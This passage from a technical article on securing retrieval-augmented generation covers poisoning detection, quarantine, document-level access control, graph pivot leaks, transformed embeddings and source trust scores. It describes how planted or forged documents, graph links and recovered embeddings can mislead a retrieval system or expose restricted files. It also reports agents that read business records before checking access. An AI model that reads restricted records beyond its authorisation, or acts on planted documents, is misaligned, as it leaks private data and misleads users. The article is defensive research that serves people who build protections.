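Those labels point to a larger problem: new official figures also contradict old ones. Patil measured false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages without government figures. RAGShield flagged none of them, but it had nothing to extract, so the result doesn't show how it treats a genuine update.

The standard deduction is a test case. The IRS (2024) announced the $15,000 figure for 2025 in October 2024, on the normal calendar. A law signed on 4 July 2025 then raised that year's deduction to $15,750 (IRS, *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*). If RAGShield had received the first official page with the new figure, all three registered sources would still have given $15,000, so κ would have been 0, and the July date would have been outside the calendar. Both checks would have marked the true figure as an attack, and the system would have kept giving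 taxpayers $15,000 until somebody updated the registry. Patil, published in April 2026, still used $15,000 as the correct answer, nine months after it went out of date.

Ordinary annual updates cause a milder form of the same problem. The registry looks up claims without their year, so the first document with next year's figure contradicts every older source. Patil does provide for people to update the registry and to review changes that fall outside the calendar. Flagging documents for human review seems the right use of the method, since RAGShield can find a mismatch in about seven milliseconds but can't establish which figure is wrong.

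### Screening other content before indexing

Figures are the easiest content to compare, because two values either match or they don't. Software can also screen the rest of a text before indexing it, but with less certainty. One method measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. As Mu and colleagues explain, early poisoned texts were often garbled, so a filter could discard passages with high perplexity. Passages that attackers generate with a language model are fluent, so such a filter is unlikely to stop them. *TriShieldRAG (2026)* adds a count of repeated words to its ingestion check.

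Other filters look for instructions aimed at the model, like those in the EchoLeak email. Results in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) suggest that these filters stop most documents that contain commands but few that merely state plausible falsehoods. The altered notice A contains no commands, so they may not stop it.

A third approach learns what the collection normally looks like and flags anything different. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 rules for military drones and robots in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*. One detector learned a boundary around the embeddings of the legitimate rules. The other flagged any rule that was about equally close to all three of the collection's categories, because the planted rules mixed vocabulary from all three. Together the detectors flagged all 24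 planted rules and no legitimate ones. However, the researchers set the second detector's threshold in the gap they had observed between these same planted and legitimate rules, so the perfect score was partly a result of that choice.

Solanki and colleagues ran their detectors on rules as the system retrieved them, but an organisation could run the same test before indexing. The test would have trouble with new subjects, because a genuine rule on an unfamiliar subject also lies far from the existing ones, and the detectors learned the boundary only once, at startup. One of the simpler detectors in the comparison did block a legitimate rule. The system permanently deletes whatever it flags, so such an error would remove a valid rule without human review.

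*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks new text for contradictions and leaves the decision to a person. The system compares each new chunk with up to 30 similar chunks from other files. If a language model judges that any pair conflicts, the system withholds the new chunk and shows a reviewer both texts. The reviewer can keep the old one, keep the new one, keep both with a tag that records the disagreement, or write a replacement.

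The test used 100 documents, each in an original version and a revised one with two false passages. Among 860 chunks, the system sent 173 cases for review, 7 of which were false alarms. The check reduced the share of affected questions for which a false passage reached the prompt from 85% to 18%. This improvement is an upper limit, because a simulated reviewer made the decisions and always kept the original, which in this test was always right. After the new tax law, a reviewer who did the same would have kept the outdated $15,000 figure.

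The judge detected 78.7% of the conflicting pairs. Those it missed were mostly identical except for one name or number, which the model detected but classed as immaterial. The change from £112 to £121 is of this type. A claim registry would catch it, while the judge can detect contradictions in wording that no number pattern covers, so an office has reason to use both. The system would have intercepted about 60% of real contradictions between independently worded Wikipedia passages.

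### Quarantine and provisional visibility

Quarantine means withholding a document while somebody checks it. The document stays outside the index, so no question can retrieve it, but the system keeps it and can admit it later. Release can follow an automatic rule, such as the one *Coverage Is Not Redundancy (2026)* describes, which uses a fixed set of test questions. The system quarantines a document that would enter the top-k for at least τ of these questions, since a text that matches so many is suspect. The document becomes eligible for release when the number of such questions falls below τ − η. The margin η stops a document near the threshold from repeatedly moving in and out of quarantine. A good but broad guide to benefits might also match many questions, so this rule too can hold back genuine documents.

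Quarantine delays everything that passes through it. For a collection that takes in news or messages continuously, the alternative is to show new items at once and check them afterwards, which leaves a period when anyone can retrieve an unchecked item. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, published in October, put a limit on that period. A new item becomes visible provisionally, with a deadline. If it passes its checks in time, it stays. If the deadline comes first, the system hides it, and a later pass brings it back for good. No item gets a second provisional period. The time for which an unchecked item is visible, E, then satisfies

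E ≤ T + δ

where T is the deadline and δ is the time the system needs to hide an item after the deadline has passed.

This works only if the timer does not wait behind the checks. In a simulated backlog, items stayed visible for 50 times the deadline when the timer shared the checkers' queue, whereas a separate timer kept to the deadline. The delay δ can also add substantially to a one-second deadline. It reached about 0.4 seconds in one database when searches relied on the database's own stored flags under relaxed consistency settings.

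Xu and colleagues tested four policies on 600 newsgroup posts, with six poisoned passages among the new items and a long queue for checking. With no checks, the targeted questions retrieved poisoned passages 49 times (the median of five runs). Checking without a deadline reduced this to 34, and checking with a one-second deadline reduced it to 7. Hiding items until they passed the checks reduced it to zero. When the checks kept up with incoming items, they finished before the deadline, so it made no difference.

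The policy that allowed no poisoned retrievals made clean items wait 6.3 seconds to appear. With provisional visibility they appeared within 3 milliseconds, but under the backlog all six clean items in each run reached their deadline unchecked and disappeared. Five of the six came back before the end of the run, after a typical gap of 5.3 seconds. Clean documents are therefore still delayed under the deadline, and a user may see an item, ask again and find it gone.

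These figures are based on a checker that never makes a mistake. Xu and colleagues also built a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages written to the pattern it was designed for, but only 4 of 64 written another way. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean items. When they replayed its decisions through the system, every poisoned passage it had wrongly passed was still visible at the end. The deadline limits how long an unchecked document can do harm, but has no effect on a false document that has passed the check. The altered notice A would pass any check that looks only at its signature and style.

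### When an urgent update is genuine

Now suppose the ministry really does raise the housing supplement mid-year, to £118 from next Monday. The signed notice contradicts every other document in the collection and arrives outside the usual schedule. The software has no evidence to distinguish it from the insider's forgery.

If the office rejects the notice, the assistant keeps quoting £112 until someone on staff spots the error. As He found with building regulations, a system can answer few questions correctly about a genuine amendment that is missing from its index. Deleting the notice permanently is worse, because nobody is then responsible for reviewing it.

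Quarantine causes the same wrong answers, but only until the review is finished. That could take ten minutes if a caseworker can ring the ministry, or four days over a bank holiday. The office can reduce the harm by marking the old rate as under review, so that the assistant warns claimants that the rate may have changed. The office should do this only when the quarantined document is a signed notice. Otherwise, anyone able to submit a forum post could attach a warning to a correct rate by contradicting it.

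Admitting the notice with a low trust score avoids the wait, but the result depends on retrieval. If the score pushes the notice out of the top-k, claimants are still told £112, and no reviewer has the case on a list. If both notices reach the prompt, the model has to choose between them. When Zahweh and colleagues admitted every revision unchecked, the model repeated a false value in only about 3% of answers to the affected questions. With one ranking method, however, correct answers fell from 62.5% to 51.0%, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. Many of those false values were implausible and so easy to dismiss, whereas the model accepted the plausible invented amendments in He's study. The same tendency to accept amendments would probably help both a genuine notice and the insider's.

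Provisional visibility suits checks that take seconds. If a person needs an hour to confirm the new rate, a one-second deadline has the same effect as quarantine. With a one-hour deadline, every claimant who asks during that hour could get an answer based on a forgery.

Quarantine is the benefits office's best choice for a signed notice that changes an existing rate, because such notices are rare and each one affects many people. A named member of staff should confirm the figure the same day, using the published regulations or a second contact at the ministry, since the person who sent the notice may be the insider. Signed notices that contradict nothing can be admitted immediately. There are too many unsigned forum posts to review, so if the office wants them, it has to admit them with a low trust score and rely on the ranking to keep them below the ministry's notices.

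## Deciding which documents a user's question may draw on

A low rank is enough for a doubtful forum post, as long as a reliable notice ranks above it. A confidential file needs a stricter rule, because using it in even one answer to the wrong person discloses it. Document C, the claimant's file, belongs in the benefits office's collection, but only her caseworker should get answers drawn from it. Because the software must give the same chunk to one user and withhold it from another, it has to check authorisation for every question.

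### Rules by role, attribute and relationship

The simplest rule is an access control list, which names the people who may open each document. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on access control in vector databases, points out that these lists become hard to maintain as staff and files multiply. Organisations therefore mostly write more general rules based on roles, attributes or relationships.

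Role-based access control gives permissions to jobs instead of people. Zhong and colleagues write the set of documents that a user u may read as

acc(u) = ⋃ φ_PA(r), taken over every role r in φ_UA(u)

where φ_UA(u) is the set of roles that u holds and φ_PA(r) is the set of documents open to role r. Someone with several roles can read whatever any one of them allows. This works well for staff manuals. It works badly for C, because a "caseworker" role would open the file to every caseworker in the office.

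Attribute-based rules compare properties of the user with properties of the document. Relationship-based rules use recorded links between people and things. Google's Zanzibar is the best-known system of this kind, and the open-source services OpenFGA and SpiceDB follow its design. Any of these methods can express the rule for C, but they differ in what the office must change when another caseworker takes over.

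| Rule type | Rule for document C | Change at a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Anyone with the role "caseworker for claimant 4127" may read it | Give the role to the new caseworker |
| Attribute | A user may read it if their staff number matches the caseworker number on the file | Change the number on every document in the case |
| Relationship | A user may read it if they are the caseworker of the person it concerns | Change one link, between caseworker and claimant |

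The relationship rule fits C best. The role rule would need a new role for every claimant, and the attribute rule leaves old numbers on any document that somebody forgets to update.

Permissions can also differ within a file. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with business databases, describes separate access checks for the person or thing a question concerns, the area of data and the individual fields. The caseworker might be allowed to see the claimant's declared income but not her medical report. A user can also be allowed an answer to only part of a question. If a member of the public asks for the current rate and the claimant's income, the system could refuse, answer about the rate and explain the omission, or ask for a narrower question. The second option is the most useful, provided the explanation doesn't confirm that the claimant has a file.

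Sometimes several people read the same answer. Sibo Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, studies assistants that remember what people told them in private and group conversations. Each remembered item carries an audience, A, the set of people who may see it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation, the item may enter the prompt only when

V ⊆ A

If a caseworker asks about a document in a chat that includes a colleague without access to it, the software leaves that document out. If it can't identify everyone in the chat, it uses only public documents.

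### How permissions reach the chunks and go stale

The rule for C is in the office's case system, but the retriever searches chunks in an index, so the ingestion software has to attach data to each chunk that links it to the rule. This can be the rule's result, stored as a list of permitted users or groups, or only the document's identifier, which the system uses to check with an authorisation service when a question arrives.

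Copied permission lists are fast because the index can apply them itself, but they become outdated. Suppose C's caseworker changes on Monday morning and the index copies permissions every night. For the rest of Monday, the former caseworker can still get answers from C through the assistant, even though the case system would no longer let her open the file, and the new caseworker can't get any. NHIMG, a publisher on identity management, advises checking how quickly the index stops returning a document to somebody who has lost access to it. This should happen immediately or within an agreed time.

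The copied access list goes stale less often if it names groups instead of people. If each chunk of C lists the group "case 4127" and the system looks up the user's groups for each question, adding a caseworker to the group requires no change to the index. The copy goes stale only when somebody changes which groups may read the file.

Querying an authorisation service avoids the need to copy permissions. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, official documentation updated in August 2026, describes a process in which the retriever fetches candidate documents, the software checks with OpenFGA whether the user may view each one, and only the permitted documents go into the prompt. One request can cover many documents. In the documentation's example, a search returns three documents, but the user, Carl, may view only the roadmap. Maheshwar (2026), in *RAG with Access Control*, an article on the site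 of the vector search service Pinecone, shows how to apply SpiceDB's rules before or after the search. This approach requires a second service to be available for every question. If that service is down, the assistant must leave out restricted documents.

Corkrean (2026), in a talk at the OSS Finance Forum, recommends combining the methods by first applying a quick, coarse filter on stored tags, such as the user's organisation, and then checking the remaining candidates against live permissions. This limits the harm from a stale tag. If the tag still lets in the former caseworker, the live check rejects her. If the tag wrongly excludes the new caseworker, she gets a poorer answer until the next copy, but nobody sees anything forbidden.

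Text that software derives from several documents needs permissions too. A summary of C and the public notice A reveals what is in C. Sibo Liu's system shows such a summary only to people who may read both sources. If somebody has access to a source only by special exception, the exception doesn't carry over to the summary, because the summary might still exist after the exception ends. The system can also write a separate summary for each audience.

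Withdrawing a document may not remove its embedding, because some indexes only mark embeddings as deleted. Liu and colleagues describe a study, Ghost Vectors, in which such embeddings stayed in the index until somebody rebuilt it, and an attacker could turn them back into text.

### Filtering before or after the top-k

Pre-filtering applies the access rules before the system chooses the top-k chunks. Post-filtering chooses the top-k chunks from the whole collection and then removes any the user isn't allowed to see. OpenFGA calls post-filtering the most common approach and says it works well when the search returns a manageable number of candidates.

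Its weakness is that forbidden chunks take up places. Let p be the share of chunks that a user may read. If permitted chunks are scattered at random through the results, then

average number left = p · k

probability that none is left = (1 − p)^k

If a user may read 20% of the collection (p = 0.2) and the system retrieves ten chunks (k = 10), the filter leaves two chunks on average. It leaves none for about 11% of questions (0.8¹⁰). For a user who may read only 1% of the collection, it leaves none about 90% of the time. To keep ten permitted chunks on average with p = 0.2, the system would have to fetch 50.

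Unauthorised documents can take more of the top ten places than their share of the collection, because results are ranked by relevance rather than drawn at random. Suppose a member of the public asks how to declare income. Claimants' files are full of declared incomes, so they could fill all ten places and push out the public guide that answers the question. A pre-filter excludes these files first, so the guide is ranked only against other public documents. Nouyep and colleagues measured the effect on 3,600 medical documents divided equally among nine access policies. Excluding unauthorised documents before ranking raised recall, the share of relevant permitted text that reached the top ten, from 0.28 to 0.44.

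Post-filtering can also disclose that forbidden documents exist. If a system normally returns ten sources and a user gets seven, three documents on that subject are probably off limits. The developer of a package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, tested this with 15 probing questions. On 13 of them, missing results showed that restricted documents existed, 17 documents in all, although no confidential text came back. An engineer who could read 13 of the 35 documents got 23 fewer results than normal across the 15 questions, while a chief executive who could read all 35 always got the full number. The test was small and the developer had a product to promote, but the mechanism is plausible, and an office that lists sources under each answer should take the risk seriously.

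Fetching more candidates reduces both problems. Corkrean suggests checking permissions in bulk and stopping once there are enough permitted chunks or the similarity falls too low. For a user with access to very little, that can mean checking much of the collection.

Pre-filtering also causes problems because of how vector databases search. Comparing a question with millions of embeddings takes too long, so most databases use an approximate index. A popular type, the HNSW graph, links each embedding to similar ones. The search starts at one embedding and repeatedly moves to neighbours closer to the question, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. Removing every forbidden embedding from the graph may also remove the links that lead to permitted ones. Specialised indexes such as ACORN give each embedding more neighbours, so a path to the permitted ones usually remains.

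Keyword search can also leak information more subtly, because its scores depend on how common each word is across the whole collection, including forbidden documents. Sibo Liu notes that these documents can therefore affect the order of permitted results even when they are not returned themselves. Only separate word statistics for each audience would prevent this.

### Separate indexes

An organisation can avoid filtering during the search by building a separate index for each role, containing only what that role may read. Every search is then fast and complete, but a document that 12 roles may read has to be stored 12 times. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Moving from one index per role to one per user could multiply storage by more than 50 while speeding up searches by less than a factor of two.

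HoneyBee looks for a compromise. It divides the collection into overlapping parts, Π = {π₁, π₂, …}, and builds an index for each. It chooses the parts to

minimise the average of C(Π, u) over all users

subject to Σ|πᵢ| / |D| ≤ α and average recall ≥ ε

Here C(Π, u) is the time a search takes for user u, |D| is the size of the collection, α is the most storage the organisation allows, as a multiple of the original collection, and ε is the lowest recall it accepts. With α = 1.4, the parts together may hold 40% more embeddings than the original collection. Finding the best division is too slow for large collections, so HoneyBee starts from a simple one and makes whichever change helps most. When a question arrives, the software looks up in a table which parts cover everything the user may read, searches them, filters out anything forbidden and merges the results. With 1.4 times the storage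 of a shared index, HoneyBee answered up to six times as fast as post-filtering.

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, make finer divisions. Their method, VEDA, first sorts the collection into blocks, each containing the chunks that exactly the same set of roles may read. An index is pure for a role if the role may read everything in it. For a mixed index, they calculate how much harder the search must work:

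λ = ⌈ chunks in the index / chunks in the index that the role may read ⌉

For a role that may read 20% of an index, λ = 5, so the search has to keep five times as many candidates, the same ratio as fetching 50 chunks to keep ten.

VEDA then rearranges the blocks. Suppose one block is open to caseworkers and managers, and another to managers alone. Copying the shared block into the managers' block gives managers a single pure index, but stores some chunks twice. Merging the two blocks takes no extra storage, but caseworkers would then have to search among chunks they can't read. VEDA makes the copies and merges that save the most search time for the storage they use, until the storage budget runs out. It builds no graph for small blocks, because comparing the question with every chunk in them is quicker. It searches the pure indexes first, and widens the search of a mixed index only if that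 could improve the results it already has.

Han and colleagues, who designed VEDA, compared it with HoneyBee on three datasets, with each question asked under a single role. VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast. Their simpler version, EffVEDA, was nearly as fast as VEDA and took 2 to 4 seconds to plan how to divide a million embeddings, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA. They also found that a single index with post-filtering is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the collection, since the filter has little to remove.

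The benefits office can do without either system. Its public documents can share one index. A caseworker with 60 open cases may have only a few thousand chunks of claimants' files, so the software can compare her question with all of them and merge the best matches with those from the public index. The search of her files is then exact, and files from other caseworkers' claimants can't displace hers from the results. Safe access still depends on a correct, current list of her cases, just as it depends on correct permissions in the other designs.

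### Exposure to the search and exposure to the model

Published results on post-filtering, which means fetching documents first and filtering them afterwards, seem to contradict each other. In their survey of RAG defences, Liu and colleagues say that this approach exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries, a figure they attribute to Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026). By contrast, Sibo Liu's post-filter let nothing forbidden reach the model.

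The difference lies largely in what they counted. The survey's appendix describes Namboothiri's measure as a "structural leak rate", the share of queries for which the system retrieved unauthorised chunks. Every post-filter fails this test by design, because it retrieves unauthorised chunks before dropping them. The rate is also high under ordinary conditions. If the user may read a share p of the chunks, and these are scattered at random, the chance that at least one of the top k is unauthorised is 1 − p^k. For k = 10, this is 86% even when the user may read 82% of the collection.

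The same appendix entry lists leaks into answers at rates of 41.3% and 29.5%, which fell to zero with authorisation-first retrieval. A filter that removed all forbidden chunks before the prompt could hardly have allowed those leaks, so some of the systems compared probably filtered later or not at all. The survey doesn't give the filter's position. The 86.1% therefore describes what the search touched and doesn't measure how often users or models saw forbidden text. In a related paper, Namboothiri defines authorisation-first retrieval as deciding what the user may have before defining the set of candidates to search.

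Sibo Liu tested a post-filter on 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations among several people, counting forbidden items in the exact text sent to the model. The post-filter took the 20 highest-ranked items regardless of permission, dropped the forbidden ones and built the prompt from the best five that remained. No prompt contained a forbidden item, compared with 82% of prompts when there was no filter.

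| Test | Where the filter acted | What counted as exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namboothiri, as reported by Liu and colleagues | After the search, exact place not given | The search returned a forbidden chunk | 86.1% of queries |
| Sibo Liu, post-filter | After ranking, before the prompt | A forbidden item was in the prompt | 0% of prompts |
| Sibo Liu, no filter | Nowhere | A forbidden item was in the prompt | 82% of prompts |
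| Nouyep and colleagues, no filter | Nowhere | The search returned a forbidden chunk | 100% of queries |

Nouyep and colleagues also report that about 86% of the individual chunks returned were unauthorised. The resemblance to Namboothiri's figure is a coincidence. With nine equal policies, 89% of chunks picked at random would be unauthorised.

Sibo Liu's post-filter also found permitted evidence exactly as often as a pre-filter, with a recall of 0.972, against 0.674 with no filter. But the test was easy, because at most eight forbidden look-alikes competed for the 20 places, so enough permitted documents always remained after filtering. Recall would often be lower for a user allowed to read only a fifth of a large collection.

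A correct post-filter can therefore keep forbidden text from the model if it runs before the prompt is built. It should also run before any other component that handles the text. If the office sends its top 50 chunks to another company's reranker and filters only the reranked list, that company has already received parts of C. Search logs and caches can also keep copies.

Row-level security moves the access check into the database. The administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies it to every query so that it never returns rows the user may not read. HoneyBee used row-level security to implement post-filtering in its experiments, where PostgreSQL searched a shared index and then dropped the rows the user could not read. This method can therefore be secure and still reduce recall or speed.

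Liu and colleagues cite a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which row-level security cut leaks between customers of a shared system from 0.2% (two leaks in 1,000 queries) to zero. With no leaks in 1,000 queries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the test by itself proves little. The design of row-level security is a better argument for it, because a query returns no forbidden rows even if a programmer forgets to add a filter, unless the application connects through an administrator's account that bypasses the rule.

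### Learned filters and wrong labels

Some systems ask a language model to judge whether a user may have a document. ARBITER, which Liu and colleagues include in their survey, filters by role in this way. On 389 queries, it was right 85% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that were correct with the share of correct items found, and 1 is perfect.) ARBITER did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter, which scored between 0.93 and 0.94, but much better than no filter, which scored between 0.32 and 0.43.

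Access rules are harder to enforce when policies are complex or questions are ambiguous. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on access rules for databases. A separate verification step reduced wrong permissions, but all the systems became less reliable as policies grew longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues cite a confidentiality filter that caught 99% of sensitive queries at best, but 74% when users left out the project's name.

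*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents, which plan their own searches over several steps, and found that they often read business records before working out which access conditions applied. The study treats this as a violation even if the final action is correct, because nobody can undo the reading. It recommends that the business systems themselves keep enforcing authorisation, with human approval for unclear cases.

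*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), a blog post, sensibly argues that language models can help people write, analyse and review access rules, but that fixed rules outside the model should make the access decision. In an encouraging example of this division from the survey, Mouzouni tested a component that chose where to search. It was right only 63% to 75% of the time, yet none of the 200 queries returned an unauthorised result. When fixed rules limit where the component can search, a poor choice makes the results less accurate but does not expose restricted documents.

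Fixed rules fail when the labels they rely on are wrong. Return to the user who may read 20% of the collection, and suppose that 5% of all labels are flipped at random between "permitted" and "forbidden". The filter then lets through 19% of the collection correctly (0.2 × 0.95) and 4% wrongly (0.8 × 0.05). Forbidden chunks make up 4/23 of what the user can search, about 17%. The chance that at least one appears in a random top ten is

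1 − (19/23)¹⁰ ≈ 0.85

An error in one label out of 20 thus exposes at least one restricted document on 85% of questions. It makes no difference whether the filter comes before or after the ranking, because it uses the same labels either way. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly, but the calculation shows how a small error rate can still expose documents often when most of the collection is off limits. Comparing a sample of labels with the source system takes relatively little work. A live check catches copying errors but not permissions that were too broad at the source, as in the companies whose Copilot users could open far more than anyone intended.

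### Forbidden documents reached through a graph

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, describes how systems that combine chunks with a knowledge graph can leak forbidden material even when the filter on chunks works perfectly. The system first finds a chunk by similarity. It then identifies the people, places and things the chunk mentions, looks them up in the graph and adds whatever is connected to them. A permitted chunk can therefore lead to forbidden material that the question would never have matched.

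Suppose a public leaflet from the benefits office mentions the Elm Street hostel, where the claimant in document C lives. A member of the public asks about help for hostel residents, and the search correctly returns the leaflet. The access filter checks only the leaflet, so when the system follows the graph from the leaflet to the hostel and then to the claimant, it adds her details to the prompt.

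Thornton measures this with Retrieval Pivot Risk, the probability that a query leaks in this way, and with the number of links between the starting chunk and the first forbidden item. An attacker can create such routes by planting as few as 10 to 20 chunks that mention the right names. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the risk across three collections was 0.95 without a defence and zero with one.

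The defence is to check authorisation at every step through the graph, as Xu and colleagues note in their survey of secure RAG. In the example, the software would stop at the link from the hostel to the claimant. These checks again require correct labels. Liu and colleagues report that the defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted.

Checking permissions at each step also requires labels on everything in the graph. LightRAG, the system in He's study, writes merged descriptions that keep no record of their sources. If LightRAG ingested C, a description of the hostel could contain the claimant's circumstances, and the check would find no permissions attached to it. Restricting the merged description to people allowed to read all of its sources would protect her, but the public would lose the harmless part. Writing a separate description for each audience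 protects her and keeps the harmless part public, but requires generating and storing more text.

### Encryption and transformed embeddings

All the filters so far rely on software that can read the whole collection. Encryption can protect the stored data even from somebody who copies the database. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose SAG, a system that encrypts each user's private chunks and their embeddings before storing them. When the user logs in and asks a question, the system decrypts that user's chunks and searches them together with the public collection. This is a form of pre-filtering, because the search excludes other users' private chunks, but it uses keys instead of labels to determine which chunks to include.

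In one version of SAG, the chunks form a chain. Each encrypted chunk contains the key to the next, which the system derives with a one-way function:

keyᵢ₊₁ = HKDF(keyᵢ, user's identity)

An attacker who steals the key to one chunk can open all the later ones but none of the earlier ones. The system has to go through the chain to decrypt it. Another version encrypts chunks independently, which is faster.

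Zhou and colleagues prove that someone who has only SAG's stored data can't tell which of two texts a chunk contains. The proof assumes that the encryption method is sound and that the keys, and everything the system computes with them, stay inside trusted hardware. It covers a stolen database, but not a permission given to the wrong person or what the model discloses to a permitted one. SAG divides data into one user's private files and public documents, so a file that a caseworker shares with her manager would need two encrypted copies or a shared key.

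Geometric access control tries to build the rules into the embeddings while leaving them searchable. A trusted server gives each access policy its own secret transformation and applies it to the policy's documents and to questions from users under that policy. In one common form, the server rotates an embedding e by R_p and attaches a marker a_p that is specific to policy p:

u_p(e) = [R_p e ; M · a_p]

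M sets the weight of the marker. The embeddings and markers all have length 1, and the markers of different policies are at right angles. The similarity between a question and a document under the same policy is proportional to their original cosine plus M², which is at least M² − 1. When their policies differ, the markers contribute nothing, and the corresponding value is at most 1. If M² > 2, every document under the user's own policy ranks above every document under another. Rotations alone also separate policies well, though without this guarantee.

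In their November 2026 critique, Nouyep and colleagues tested three published methods and a combination of two of them. No search returned a document from the wrong policy, but anyone with the vector database could sort the transformed embeddings by policy almost perfectly, using ordinary clustering and no keys. An attacker who also had 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the correct search results. Forging a question under another policy required between 200 and 1,800 pairs.

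Such pairs are hard to get, since the attacker would normally need help from the company that runs the database. One method is easier to attack this way because it uses the same rotation for all policies. A user can learn the rotation from documents they are allowed to read, and then needs only one pair from the target policy. Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the transformations periodically and having a trusted server authenticate every question.

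With such a server in place, the transformation seems to add little. Its main attraction is that the organisation need not trust the database provider, but the provider can still sort the documents by policy and, with enough pairs, recover the embeddings. Recall in the test was 0.44, the same as with a pre-filter. For document C, the office would do better to use an ordinary pre-filter and encrypt the stored files.

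## What a trust score measures and how it is obtained

A member of the public is allowed to read three of the benefits office's documents: this year's notice A, forum post B and last year's notice D. Each gives a different rate for the housing supplement, and the access rules don't determine which one to use. The system needs trust scores to choose between them, but a source can have a good score even when one of its documents, or a single claim, is unreliable.

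### Sources, documents and claims

A source's trust score is an average over what it has published. It helps with a new document that nobody has checked, but it can't distinguish the ministry's current notice, A, from its outdated one, D. Giving D a low score isn't right either, because a claimant disputing last year's payments needs it. The office has to score the claim instead ("£104 is this year's rate"), using the period of validity stored with each chunk.

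A low source score can also count against a true claim. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that low-quality news sites often reprint articles from agencies such as the Associated Press, so much of what they publish is accurate. Similarly, another forum user might copy the £112 correctly from notice A. Ranking that copy low does no harm while notice A is in the collection, but a low ranking does do harm when the forum is the only place that mentions, say, that a local office has closed.

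Some accurate pages need a warning because their publisher gains from the reader's decision. Imagine a firm that charges for help with benefit claims and publishes a correct guide to the supplement. Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose scoring such a page separately for each question. A reviewer rates it from 0 to 1 on the publisher's stake in the answer (I), how hard the page pushes one choice (A), how far it hides the publisher's interest (O) and how independent it looks (P). The score is the geometric mean of the four:

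S = (I · A · O · P)^(1/4)

If somebody asks how much the supplement is, the firm has no stake in the answer, so I = 0 and S = 0. If somebody asks whether to pay for help with a claim, the ratings might be 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75, which gives S = 0.73. With a score this high, the system should state the firm's interest beside the evidence or leave the page out, although the score doesn't mean the page is false. Zhou and Qian send pages to a person when the evidence about the publisher is missing. For the guide, stating the interest is better because leaving the page out would lose correct information.

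The formula doesn't account for the model reading pages in chunks. If the firm declares its interest at the foot of the page, O and therefore the whole score fall to 0, and the page passes without a label, even though the chunk with the advice may not include the declaration.

In a pilot, two reviewers split 200 web pages for 20 questions, so only one person rated each page. Of the 186 pages they could score, 39% scored 0.5 or higher. The share was 55% for product recommendations and for software comparisons, and 20% for health, money and local services. Removing the pages that scored 0.5 or higher would have left an average of 5.7 of the ten pages per question. Zhou and Qian generated no answers, so it is not yet known whether this triage improves them.

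### Ratings by type and by website

The easiest trust score to obtain is a fixed value for each type of source. Garg, Raj and D (2025), in *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, grade sources from A (highly reliable) to E (unreliable) and use F for those they can't judge. The benefits office might give 0.95 to signed ministry notices, 0.8 to council web pages and 0.2 to forum posts. It would choose these numbers to put the sources in order of preference, without measuring how often each is right.

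For the open web, several organisations publish ratings of whole sites. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, the company NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and treats sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. Lin and colleagues compared NewsGuard's ratings with five other sets and found that the sets mostly agreed on which sites were better, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.32 to 0.86.

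Lin and colleagues then built a single score for 11,520 sites. No set of ratings covered every site. NewsGuard had rated 8,178, and one group of fact-checkers only 60, so the researchers estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis to find the single scale that accounted for the most variation in the ratings, which was 68%. On that scale, Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News, a health site, 0.00. The published scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings because the company restricts their publication.

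Users of these scores must also choose a cut-off, which shapes a system's policy as much as the score does. Three papers treat the same Fox News rating differently. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) counts sites as high-quality from 0.5, which includes Fox News. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) puts Fox News in its middle group, labelled "questionable", which covers scores from 0.33 to 0.66. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on the trustworthiness of news articles and prefers evidence from sites that score at least 0.7, a threshold Fox News does not meet.

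Many sites have no rating. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found ratings for 71.5% of the news sites that AI search systems cited, and these sites received 80.8% of the citations. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found ratings for 40.9% of British and American sources, while ratings for most Brazilian sources were unavailable. Alwasiak and colleagues give an unlisted site a score of 0.0, the same as Natural News. Since the list covers news sites, many government sites would probably get 0.0 too. Garg's design is better because it has a separate grade for "cannot judge."

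### Agreement between sources

Software can instead estimate how often a source is right. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google researchers tried this for the whole web. Search engines had until then judged pages largely by the links between them, but the researchers judged pages by their facts. They scored 119 million pages using 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web. Because that software can misread a correct page, their statistical model estimated extraction errors separately from errors on the page itself.

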